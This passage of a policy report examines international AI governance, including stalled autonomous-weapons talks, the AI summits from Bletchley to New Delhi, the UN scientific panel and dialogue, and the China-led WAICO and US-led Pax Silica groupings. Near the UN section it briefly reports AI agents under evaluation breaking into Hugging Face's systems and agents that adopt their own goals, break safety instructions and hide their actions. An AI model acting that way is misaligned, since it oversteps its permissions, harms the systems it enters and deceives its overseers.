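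The majority was also less united than its size suggests. In 2023 Australia, Japan, Poland and South Korea voted in favour but insisted that the CCW remain the main forum. South Africa voted for the resolution but abstained on the paragraph requesting a report, because it thought the report would interfere with the experts' work. Voting for the resolution therefore did not commit a state to negotiating outside the CCW if the talks there failed. The resolutions contained no threat to do so either, and the 2025 text, for example, called on the CCW's parties to finish the work.

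Refusing also carried no penalty like the loss of trade and payments that India faced outside the Montreal Protocol. The United States and Russia both objected, so neither had to take all the blame. Guterres could appeal to them and campaigners could criticise them, but their armies already had a use for the technology.

The majority's remaining leverage is the threat to negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch recommended doing the same for autonomous weapons in 2021. Brazil could lead such talks, but it would first have to drop its objection to negotiating in parallel to the CCW, which it was still using in 2023 to explain its abstention on cluster munitions. As long as Brazil and most other supporters prefer the CCW, the United States and Russia have little reason to fear that blocking a treaty there will lead to one elsewhere.

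## AI summits and UN AI bodies: nearly every state takes part, few are bound

The talks on autonomous weapons stalled because Russia and the United States could block a binding result. Governments have discussed civilian AI separately, at summits since 2023 and more recently at the United Nations. No government has needed a veto at the summits, because none of their texts has been legally binding. India and the EU have signed a statement at every summit, and Brazil at all but one. Governments that agree on little else have signed too, which makes the signatures hard to interpret.

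### Bletchley and Seoul: the language of severe risk

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and six EU states, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), as did the EU. They wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and that they were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

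The governments promised much less than this language might suggest. They resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, which left each of them to judge what was appropriate. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but each would write its own policies, which could differ. The declaration set no deadlines and no way of checking what governments did, and its firmest plan was to meet again in 2024.

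The list of signatories was the main achievement. The United States and China accepted the same description of the danger, even though the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China a year earlier. India and Brazil also signed, which made it harder to dismiss catastrophic risk as a preoccupation of rich countries, although they had few reasons to refuse a text that committed them to so little.

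South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit, in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024. It produced two texts, reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of the United States, nine of its allies and close partners, and the EU signed a declaration supporting AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. India signed the ministers' statement, but China and Brazil signed neither text.

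The ministers' statement was the most specific of the series. It described models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers aimed to identify thresholds at which the risk "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Companies made firmer promises at Seoul than governments did. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu AI, said they would set their own thresholds and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

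### Paris and New Delhi: from risk to access

France and India co-chaired the third summit in Paris in February 2025. About sixty countries and organisations signed its statement, including China, India, Brazil and the EU. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories say they have launched actions "to advance the public interest and to bridge digital divides". The statement now listed safety as one of several qualities, calling for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" (DW, 2025). It did not include the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

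The United States and Britain refused to sign the text, although it regulated nothing. Washington gave no immediate reason, as Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters, but Vice President JD Vance used the summit to warn against "excessive regulation". Britain first said only that it signed initiatives that were in its national interest. It later complained that the text gave too little practical clarity about global governance and did not address harder questions about national security.

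India's signature in Paris is weak evidence that the statement was fair, because India co-chaired the summit and a co-chair seldom refuses a text it helped to write. The signature does show that India was willing to sign an AI statement that the United States had rejected.

In February 2026 India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi, the first in a developing country. By 24 February, 91 countries and organisations had joined its declaration, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). A slightly earlier list, in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lacks Costa Rica and Guatemala. Adding them gives 89 countries, the EU and a UN fund for agriculture. The signatories include all 27 EU states, the United States, China, Brazil, Britain, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

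Such a group could agree because the text commits its signatories to little, and the word "voluntary" appears in it ten times. The signatories "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which they call a "voluntary and non-binding framework" for promoting access to basic AI resources. They also take note of a collection of successful uses of AI, a network of scientific institutions and principles for retraining workers. In diplomatic usage, a government that takes note of a document acknowledges it without endorsing its contents.

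The New Delhi declaration does not address severe risk. It never uses the word "risk", which occurs about eighteen times in the Bletchley Declaration, or the word "safety". In its section on security, the signatories recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and agree that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important.

The change of hosts explains part of this shift. The events were called the AI Safety Summit in Britain, the AI Action Summit in France and the AI Impact Summit in India. But the Seoul texts had already put innovation and inclusivity beside safety, and a new American administration hostile to international AI rules took office three weeks before the Paris summit. India had signed the ministers' warning about biological weapons in Seoul. When it hosted the summit in New Delhi, leaving such language out suited its priorities and probably helped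 to bring the United States back.

Many other governments seem to share those priorities. The organisers of a July 2026 UN meeting on AI governance collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that only governments ranked capacity-building (help with the skills, computing power and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI) first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

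The access agenda was as weak as the safety agenda it replaced. The New Delhi declaration promises poorer countries no money, computing power or technology. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, industrial countries paid for a fund. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, asked for commitments backed by financing and measurable progress, which the New Delhi declaration does not contain.

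### The criticism of New Delhi

India was the first host to open its summit to the public, and it recorded 600,000 participants, compared with about a hundred at Bletchley. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, credit the summit with a less Western agenda built around middle powers and "AI sovereignty", a country's control over the AI it relies on. But they think large technology companies set much of its tone.

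Civil society groups ran accredited sessions, and the government had set up working groups before the summit. But the organisers did not admit civil society groups on the day heads of state and senior executives attended. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) argue that the host gave these groups a place without negotiating the terms with them, and that their discussions had little connection with the actual decisions. For them, the lasting image of the summit is Prime Minister Narendra Modi holding hands with a row of technology executives, all men and mostly American. Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) criticises the host's "visible cosiness" with companies whose investment it wanted.

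The critics show that executives were prominent, but not that any of them changed the declaration. Still, a government courting American investment had a reason to prefer "industry-led voluntary measures", whatever their merits. Like a side payment, the investment makes India's endorsement of light rules for American companies weaker evidence that the rules are fair.

Alanoca and Okolo also question what sovereignty means when a government builds essential services on a company's closed model that it cannot audit. Hickok and colleagues warn that much of the world could end up renting its models from large technology companies. India's multi-alignment gives it a choice of suppliers, but that does not let it inspect their models.

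Excluding civil society had a more direct effect if those groups would have pressed for the human rights language that Hickok and colleagues find lacking in the declaration. Hickok and colleagues also criticise the whole summit series for having no secretariat and no procedure for checking whether governments do what they announced. As a result, nobody in Paris was responsible for asking what had happened to the thresholds planned in Seoul. Switzerland was confirmed as the 2027 host only during the New Delhi summit.

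### A panel and a dialogue for every state

The early summits were open only to invited governments. In September 2024 the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI published *Governing AI for Humanity*, which compared seven leading non-UN AI initiatives, including the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement. The report found that seven rich countries, including the United States, France and Germany, had taken part in all seven initiatives, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none.

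India and Brazil were not among the 118 because both had signed at Bletchley. Western governments sometimes treat the two countries' presence as a substitute for the developing world's, but the 118 had not authorised either country to speak for them.

The advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. The General Assembly created both without a vote on 26 August 2025 (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and summarise existing research in an annual report. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI, and its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting open to every government,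 along with companies, researchers and civil society. Its co-chairs write a summary, so governments do not negotiate or sign a text.

The United States turned against the panel when the Assembly appointed its members in February 2026. The American delegate asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records 117 votes in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). Ukraine said it supported the panel but objected to an expert nominated by Russia who, by Ukraine's account, helped to manage a state-owned bank. The other 72 members did not vote.

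Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Uruguay, speaking for a group of developing countries that includes India and Brazil, regretted that a vote had been called. Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the EU and fifteen other states, among them Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. These governments had reason to avoid annoying Washington, so their support is better evidence than China's that the panel is even-handed. They still risked little by supporting it, because the panel has no power to give orders.

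On 1 July 2026 the panel released a preliminary report. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) cites the panel's estimate that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 percent. That leaves 10 percent for India, Brazil, the EU and the rest of the world. The panel also warned that many countries cannot evaluate the most advanced systems for themselves.

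The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6–7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts the number of countries above 170. Estonia's Rein Tammsaar, who chaired the meeting with Egriselda López of El Salvador, had hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference that founded the UN.

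The co-chairs' summary is far more modest. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes four areas of "emerging convergence". The first is that AI could greatly help development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Few governments would dispute either statement, and neither requires anyone to act.

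The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was more pointed in a brief it published on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The brief covers an incident that July, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the findings.

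Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let it do so. Bengio said all three had now occurred together in a real system. The simplest lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel worried more that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control but suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure could spread across borders.

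This brief brought severe risk back into a forum that belongs to every state, seven months after the New Delhi signatories left it out of the text they signed. The experts could do this because they did not need 91 governments to approve their wording.

### Signatories against obligations

A common criticism of these initiatives is that they gained members by asking less of them.

| Text or decision | Who joined | United States | China | India | Brazil | EU | Most demanding undertaking |
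|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Study frontier risks together and write national policies to address them |
| Seoul leaders' declaration (2024) | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Support safety institutes and cooperation between them |
| Seoul ministers' statement (2024) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Try to propose thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit |
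| Paris statement (2025) | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pursue shared priorities, including narrower digital divides |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | 89 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Take note of voluntary frameworks and keep cooperating |
| Vote on the UN panel's members (2026) | 117 countries in favour | Against | In favour | Not against | Not against | Supported | Appoint forty experts to report each year |

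None of the listed undertakings is legally binding, so the later texts did not give up a legal duty to gain more signatures, but they did become less specific. The Seoul ministers named particular dangers and set themselves a task with a deadline, while the much larger group in New Delhi did neither.

The rest of the table fits the criticism less well. The Paris statement was less demanding than the Seoul one, yet the United States and Britain did not sign it. The Seoul ministers' statement was more specific than the Bletchley Declaration but had only one country fewer. The number of signatories also grew because the hosts invited more governments. Britain chose a small group for Bletchley, whereas India wanted as many countries as possible. The New Delhi list has 61 more countries than the Bletchley list, and some of the newcomers might well have signed the Bletchley text if asked.

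The American record suggests that states can find institutions as hard to accept as obligations. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the members of a UN panel that could not bind it, but signed the New Delhi declaration the same month. Its stated objection to the panel was that AI was not a proper matter for the UN. A plan with no obligations may therefore still lose American support if it gives the UN a continuing role. The New Delhi declaration avoided this problem by creating no permanent body.

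The New Delhi declaration is the most clearly non-aligned text of the series, since both leading AI powers signed it and it favours neither. But a state's signature is almost no evidence that the declaration is even-handed. Suppose, again for illustration, that a non-aligned state signs an even-handed declaration with probability 0.95 and a self-serving one with probability 0.9, because signing creates no obligations. An observer who was 40 percent confident that the declaration was even-handed should be only 41 percent confident after seeing the signature.

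### Facts and meetings before rules

Supporters of the UN track can reply that governments need shared facts and the habit of meeting before they can agree on rules. The ozone treaties are a good precedent. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to research and information exchange but did not require cuts in CFCs. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later and built on scientists' findings and an existing group of negotiators.

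By contrast, governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 and still have no binding rules. Regular meetings were not enough, because the states with the most advanced weapons never came to want limits on them. Frontier AI developers may resist limits too because, unlike CFC producers, they have no substitute to sell.

AI may also leave policymakers less time to act. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel acknowledges that policymakers need evidence but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. The brief on Hugging Face appeared about ten weeks after the incident, which is fast for a UN body but slow for a field where companies release new models every few weeks.

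Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) accepts that the Dialogue cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China, and considers what other countries can usefully do together. Costa Rica proposed in Geneva that countries agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable categories of risk and compatible ways of reporting incidents. A developer in a smaller country could then show that it complies with several countries' rules without paying for certification in each. Such an agreement would also make later rules easier to write, though it would do little to restrain frontier developers in the meantime.

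Capacity-building could serve the same purpose. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, argue that countries cannot govern AI safely without trained regulators, judges and auditors. If they are right, the governments that ranked capacity-building above safety were asking for something safety requires. How far this holds depends on how the money is spent. A regulator who can test a frontier model helps with both safety and access, but a new data centre may help only with access.

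Bąk and colleagues also want each Dialogue to end with a few named tasks, people responsible for them and a schedule for regular reports. They suggest learning from the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members take turns answering questions about their human rights records. A government under review has to explain itself in public, though nobody can force it to change. This may be the most demanding arrangement available to a group that includes both the United States and China. India and Brazil could accept it without endorsing either country's rules.

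The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, informed by the panel's next annual report. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urges the new co-chairs to use the panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" as they prepare. By then the UN will have a new Secretary-General, who could neglect the Dialogue but not abolish it, because the General Assembly created it. Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva the same year, and the United Arab Emirates has said that it will host the one in 2028. A common format for reporting incidents like the one at Hugging Face is among the easiest proposals to agree on, though the companies with the most to report would be American, and their government voted against the UN panel's members.

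## The Chinese-led and American-led AI groupings: Brazil joined one, India the other

The AI summits and the new UN bodies brought together governments from both camps, but China and the United States have also each founded their own grouping. Brazil joined the Chinese one, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), when 29 states founded it in July 2026. India joined the American one, Pax Silica, which deals with the supply of chips and the minerals needed to make them. Neither country has joined both, though a policy of multi-alignment might have led them to do so.

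### The members of WAICO

China proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025. CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, presents the proposal as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide. No country formally announced its membership during the following year, as Reuters noted in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres attending.

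China publicised the number of members more than their names. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) names only five signatories besides China: Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. Zol FM's *China impulsa la gobernanza global de la IA* cites the Russian agency Sputnik for the news that Brazil had signed.

Supercar Blondie, a popular motoring and technology site, lists all 29 founders in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*. The list is unofficial, but it matches the Reuters count of ten African and twelve Asian founders. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to a notice in Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

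| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
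| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

The table lists 37 countries. By 9 November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, Xinhua, 2026).

None of the 37 signatories belongs to the EU, NATO or the OECD, a group of mostly rich market democracies. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the AI conference that opened in Shanghai the next day, so many governments that sent officials probably chose not to sign.

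### An organisation still to be built

The founding agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is meant to promote international cooperation and keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". The RCC, which links the communications authorities of former Soviet states, lists more practical functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work with one another and supporting open-source software.

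Of these, standards could matter most. If members adopt a common method for testing AI products, a company that passes the test in one country can sell in the others without repeating it. Companies whose products already meet the standard gain an advantage over competitors that have to redesign theirs. China has far more AI companies than any other member, so a standard based on Chinese practice would favour its exporters even if it were technically sound.

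Whether members can prevent this depends on how WAICO makes decisions. The foreign ministry's account of the agreement gives no voting rule, list of organs or scale of contributions. If every member has one vote, the others could easily outvote China. If votes depend on contributions, China would probably control the organisation. In the Chinese-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, major decisions need 75 percent of the votes and China has about 26 percent, so it can block them alone. Brazil would have much less influence in WAICO under that rule than under the equal voting that developing countries won in the Montreal Protocol's fund.

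Training is the clearest benefit WAICO offers so far. President Xi Jinping promised thousands of places for people from developing countries, according to *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out*, an article by The Rio Times' automated newsroom. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said in November that the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. Governments ranked capacity-building first in their submissions to the UN's AI meeting in July, and the New Delhi summit declaration had promised poorer countries nothing as specific as Xi's offer.

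China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Guo said that China was the first member to ratify and that the organisation still had to be brought into operation. Brazil had therefore signed the agreement but was not yet bound by it. It is also unclear whether membership will require much, since The Rio Times describes the text as closer to a declaration of intent than a binding rulebook.

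### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of silicon and other minerals that chipmakers need. A few countries dominate most stages of chip production. China refines most of the world's rare earths, Taiwan makes most advanced chips, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print the finest circuits. A government that controls one stage can stop production at every later stage.

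India was not at the first meeting of the American-led initiative but joined in February 2026, during the AI summit in New Delhi. The Netherlands attended the first meeting, and Greece is one of the EU states that have signed the founding declaration.

On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration. Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026) lists the signatories as India, the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They include no EU state and none of the 37 identified members of WAICO.

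The signatories agreed that economic security is fundamental to national security and that safeguarding AI supply chains is a "shared endeavour". They also set out a common understanding of which technologies and infrastructure are sensitive. Five working groups are to deal with:

- "pro-innovation" policy frameworks
- the adoption of AI in important sectors
- supply-chain cooperation
- safe harbours and security hubs for supply chains
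- the security and resilience of AI

The official names of some groups refer to "Super Intelligence" because President Donald Trump has ordered the US government to use that term for AI.

| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | China | United States |
| Start | July 2026 | December 2025 |
| Form | Organisation created by treaty | Partnership based on declarations |
| Main offer | Training, shared standards and open-source software | Cooperation on chips, minerals and infrastructure |
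| India | Outside | Joined in 2026 |
| Brazil | Founding signatory | Did not sign the San Francisco Declaration |
| EU states | None among the 37 identified | Some take part, but none signed in San Francisco |

Pax Silica is not a plan to govern frontier AI. None of its five working groups is meant to limit what developers build, and "pro-innovation" usually means light regulation. WAICO claims a role in governance, but its announced work is to spread AI and make systems compatible. India and Brazil could therefore join without accepting any restraint on powerful models, so their signatures are weak evidence of whether they would accept it.

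### Open membership or trusted partners

China had objected to exclusive groupings before Pax Silica existed. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it opposed forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' development of AI. Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian argued along similar lines in early 2025, calling for equal rights, opportunities and rules and a non-discriminatory environment, according to the Brazilian news outlet Brasil de Fato.

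Guterres lent this argument some support in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. But China is itself one of those few countries, and Guterres's presence did not make WAICO a UN body. Every state could already attend the UN's Global Dialogue on AI, so to justify a second global forum, WAICO would have to do something the Dialogue cannot, such as run a training programme.

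The American case for choosing partners is based on how supply chains fail. In its statement on the San Francisco Declaration, the State Department argued that no nation can secure the foundations of AI alone, and that prosperity will last only as long as the infrastructure that supports it. A chip factory in Japan cannot run without materials from abroad, and a partner that passes restricted chips to a rival weakens the controls of all the others. China strengthened this argument in 2025 when it restricted rare earth exports, which disrupted carmakers in India and elsewhere.

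The case for each grouping has a weakness that the other side can exploit. Pax Silica may need to be selective because it is a supply partnership, but countries outside it could get chips later or pay more for them without having had any say. It is also aligned by design, because its purpose is to reduce dependence on China. WAICO says that any country may join, but its rules could still favour China, its sponsor. It could in principle become non-aligned if its members took control of it.

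### Brazil's reasons for joining

Brazil's government had argued for wider participation in AI governance before China proposed WAICO. In Paris in February 2025, foreign minister Mauro Vieira called for an inclusive international process with adequate representation of developing countries and a role for the UN, O Mundo Diplomático reported. He warned that AI could seriously harm democracies if a few actors controlled it without checks. That July, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told BRICS leaders that AI must not be a "privilege for the few".

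WAICO meets part of this demand. Nearly all of its members are developing countries, and Brazil can help write its first rules, which it could not do for the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. WAICO does less to address Vieira's concern about democracy, because many of its members are not democracies and China already dominates the technology within the group.

Brazil also had commercial reasons to join WAICO. In May 2025 it signed an AI memorandum with China covering infrastructure, training and the exchange of experience with applications, according to Brasil de Fato's *China-Brazil AI agreement reinforces joint researches and infrastructure development* (2025). Forum Macao's *Brazil and China Strengthen AI Co-operation to Support State Capacity* (2026) describes a further agreement between the science ministry, the federal data-processing service Serpro and the Chinese company iFlytek,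 from which Brazil expects joint development and a transfer of knowledge. The United States had put iFlytek on a trade blacklist in 2019, accusing it of involvement in China's repression of Uyghurs, but Brazil was still willing to work with the company. According to Forum Macao, the two governments were also discussing cloud computing, semiconductors and critical minerals when Brazil joined WAICO.

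Brazil has not modelled its AI regulation on China's. Its main AI bill, PL 2338, which the Senate passed in December 2024, follows the European approach of setting legal duties according to the risk of how a system is used. It would ban the most dangerous uses and require developers and users of high-risk systems to assess their effects on people's rights. The Rio Times therefore sees Brazil's membership of WAICO as a hedge that lets it work with China while keeping its law close to Europe's. The newspaper also connects the decision to join with Brazil's trade and political disputes with the United States in 2026.

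The bill and WAICO membership are compatible for now because WAICO has no rules that could conflict with Brazilian law. They could conflict if WAICO adopted a safety test that Brazilian regulators considered too weak. Brazil could then apply its own test at home, but it would lose some of the benefit of a common standard. A company selling in both Europe and the WAICO countries might have to pay for two certifications.

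Brazilians elected a president and a Congress in October 2026. The vote did not immediately change Brazil's place in WAICO, because Lula's government had already signed the agreement and the next presidential term begins on 5 January 2027. It could still affect ratification, because Congress has to approve a treaty before the president can ratify it. A government that wanted closer ties with Washington could leave the agreement unratified without formally withdrawing. But a change of president does not always change Brazil's treaty policy, as Lula showed by keeping Brazil in the Budapest Convention. Brazil would be more likely to stay in WAICO after a similar change if its officials had come to find the organization's training and technology useful.

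### India's reasons for choosing the other grouping

WAICO's location in Shanghai and Pakistan's place among its founders probably counted against it with the Indian government. On the evening of the signing, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, met his Pakistani counterpart, Ishaq Dar, and described WAICO as a project that China was pursuing with like-minded countries, according to *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理* (吳, 2026). He offered closer coordination with Pakistan on AI. A year earlier, a senior Indian general had accused China of giving Pakistan live information about Indian deployments during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. India therefore had reason to be wary of sharing technical information in a body that had China and Pakistan as founding members.

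But these reasons don't fully explain why India stayed out of WAICO, since it already belongs to two organisations that include Pakistan and have offices in Beijing. India and Pakistan both joined the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body, in 2017, and India is a founding member and the second-largest shareholder of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. The bank gave India loans and a large share of the votes, whereas WAICO offers mainly training and standards. India has its own training programmes and would rather write standards than adopt Chinese ones. It had also presented itself as a voice of the Global South at its own AI summit five months earlier, and joining WAICO would have meant supporting China's rival claim to that role.

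India also loses little by staying out. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models (the numerical settings that determine a model's behaviour), so Indian developers can download and run them without India joining WAICO. Developers still need a supplier for advanced chips, but most of those used in Indian data centres are American designs, and Chinese manufacturers struggle to make enough comparable ones even for their own market.

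India had already seen how American policy could affect its supply of advanced AI chips. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced limits on how many of these chips most countries, including India, could import. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May, just before companies had to comply. India could not know what would replace it, and joining an American supply partnership offered some protection against new restrictions.

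Membership may do little to protect India's access to chips. According to the State Department's summary, the San Francisco Declaration promises cooperation and working groups but no quantity of chips. Membership does give Indian officials a regular place to argue for access, and it may attract companies that want to move factories out of China. India has good reasons to take part even if it does not trust Washington to keep supplying it, but it has gained less than the word "partnership" suggests.

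### The BRICS texts that both countries signed

India and Brazil have still endorsed statements on AI alongside China. At their summit in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025, the BRICS leaders signed a declaration on the global governance of AI. D'Auria's *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few* reports that they called for fair and inclusive access for every country, whatever its level of development. China proposed WAICO just under three weeks later with a similar appeal to the Global South.

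The BRICS leaders discussed AI again in New Delhi in September 2026. Their declaration covered access, safety, security, digital skills and preparing workers for new jobs. Xi also proposed that BRICS cooperate on open-source AI and large language models. The group already had an AI cooperation centre in Shanghai, which China set up in July 2024.

India's conduct suggests that it will cooperate with China on AI where it can control the wording. BRICS works by consensus, so India can block any sentence, and as host in 2026 it led the drafting. WAICO grew out of a Chinese proposal, and India was not assured a veto. India's record on the two cybercrime treaties fits this pattern.

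The BRICS texts require little of their signatories. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, an opinion article in an Indian newspaper, MK (2026) criticizes the New Delhi declaration for acknowledging the risks of AI without offering any restraint on frontier development, even though the heads of leading American companies had just called for a slower pace. MK wants India to propose a temporary agreement with outside inspections and a fixed review date. He would pair it with wider access to computing power, because a pause alone could preserve the lead of American and Chinese companies. This concern resembles India's old objection to the NPT, and it suggests that an Indian government might demand such access in return for supporting restraint.

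### Whose reputation the signatures changed

Brazil's membership makes WAICO look somewhat less Chinese. In 2024 Brazil declined to join the Belt and Road Initiative, China's worldwide infrastructure programme, which Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan had all joined, so its signature is better evidence than theirs that a government with other options found WAICO acceptable. Indonesia, South Africa and Kenya also make the membership look more varied. Vietnam is perhaps the most surprising signatory, since it disputes large areas of the South China Sea with China. However, it sent only a chargé d'affaires, a diplomat standing in for the ambassador, to sign.

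Several things limit this effect. Brazil wanted Chinese technology and gave up nothing by signing, so it might well have joined even a self-serving organisation. A signature from Germany, or even from neutral Austria, would have been more persuasive because few people expect EU states to join a Chinese-led body. China also weakened the effect of Brazil's support by leaving Brazil out of the official announcement while naming Russia and Pakistan.

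WAICO members' first decisions will be better evidence. If they adopt equal voting, choose a leader from outside China and change a Chinese proposal at Brazil's request, outsiders will have reason to believe that Brazil has real influence. Brazil's presence will be much less reassuring if Chinese officials run the secretariat and the standards match what Chinese companies already use.

Brazil has lost little independence so far. The Rio Times calls its decision to join WAICO a hedge, which fits a country with a European-style AI bill better than the newspaper's earlier statement that membership puts Brazil inside Beijing's orbit. The agreement with iFlytek is a more serious risk than WAICO. If Brazilian government services came to depend on a Chinese supplier, Brazil would find it hard to oppose China on AI, whatever its treaty commitments.

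India's membership changes perceptions of Pax Silica less than Brazil's changes perceptions of WAICO. India is the least expected of the ten San Francisco signatories, since most of the others are American allies, while India still buys Russian weapons and belongs to BRICS. But India shares the initiative's purpose. It has a border dispute with China and wants to attract factories leaving China, so an observer in Nairobi or Jakarta learns little about the fairness of Pax Silica from India's decision to join. Beijing would not see the partnership as neutral whoever joined, because it is directed against dependence on China.

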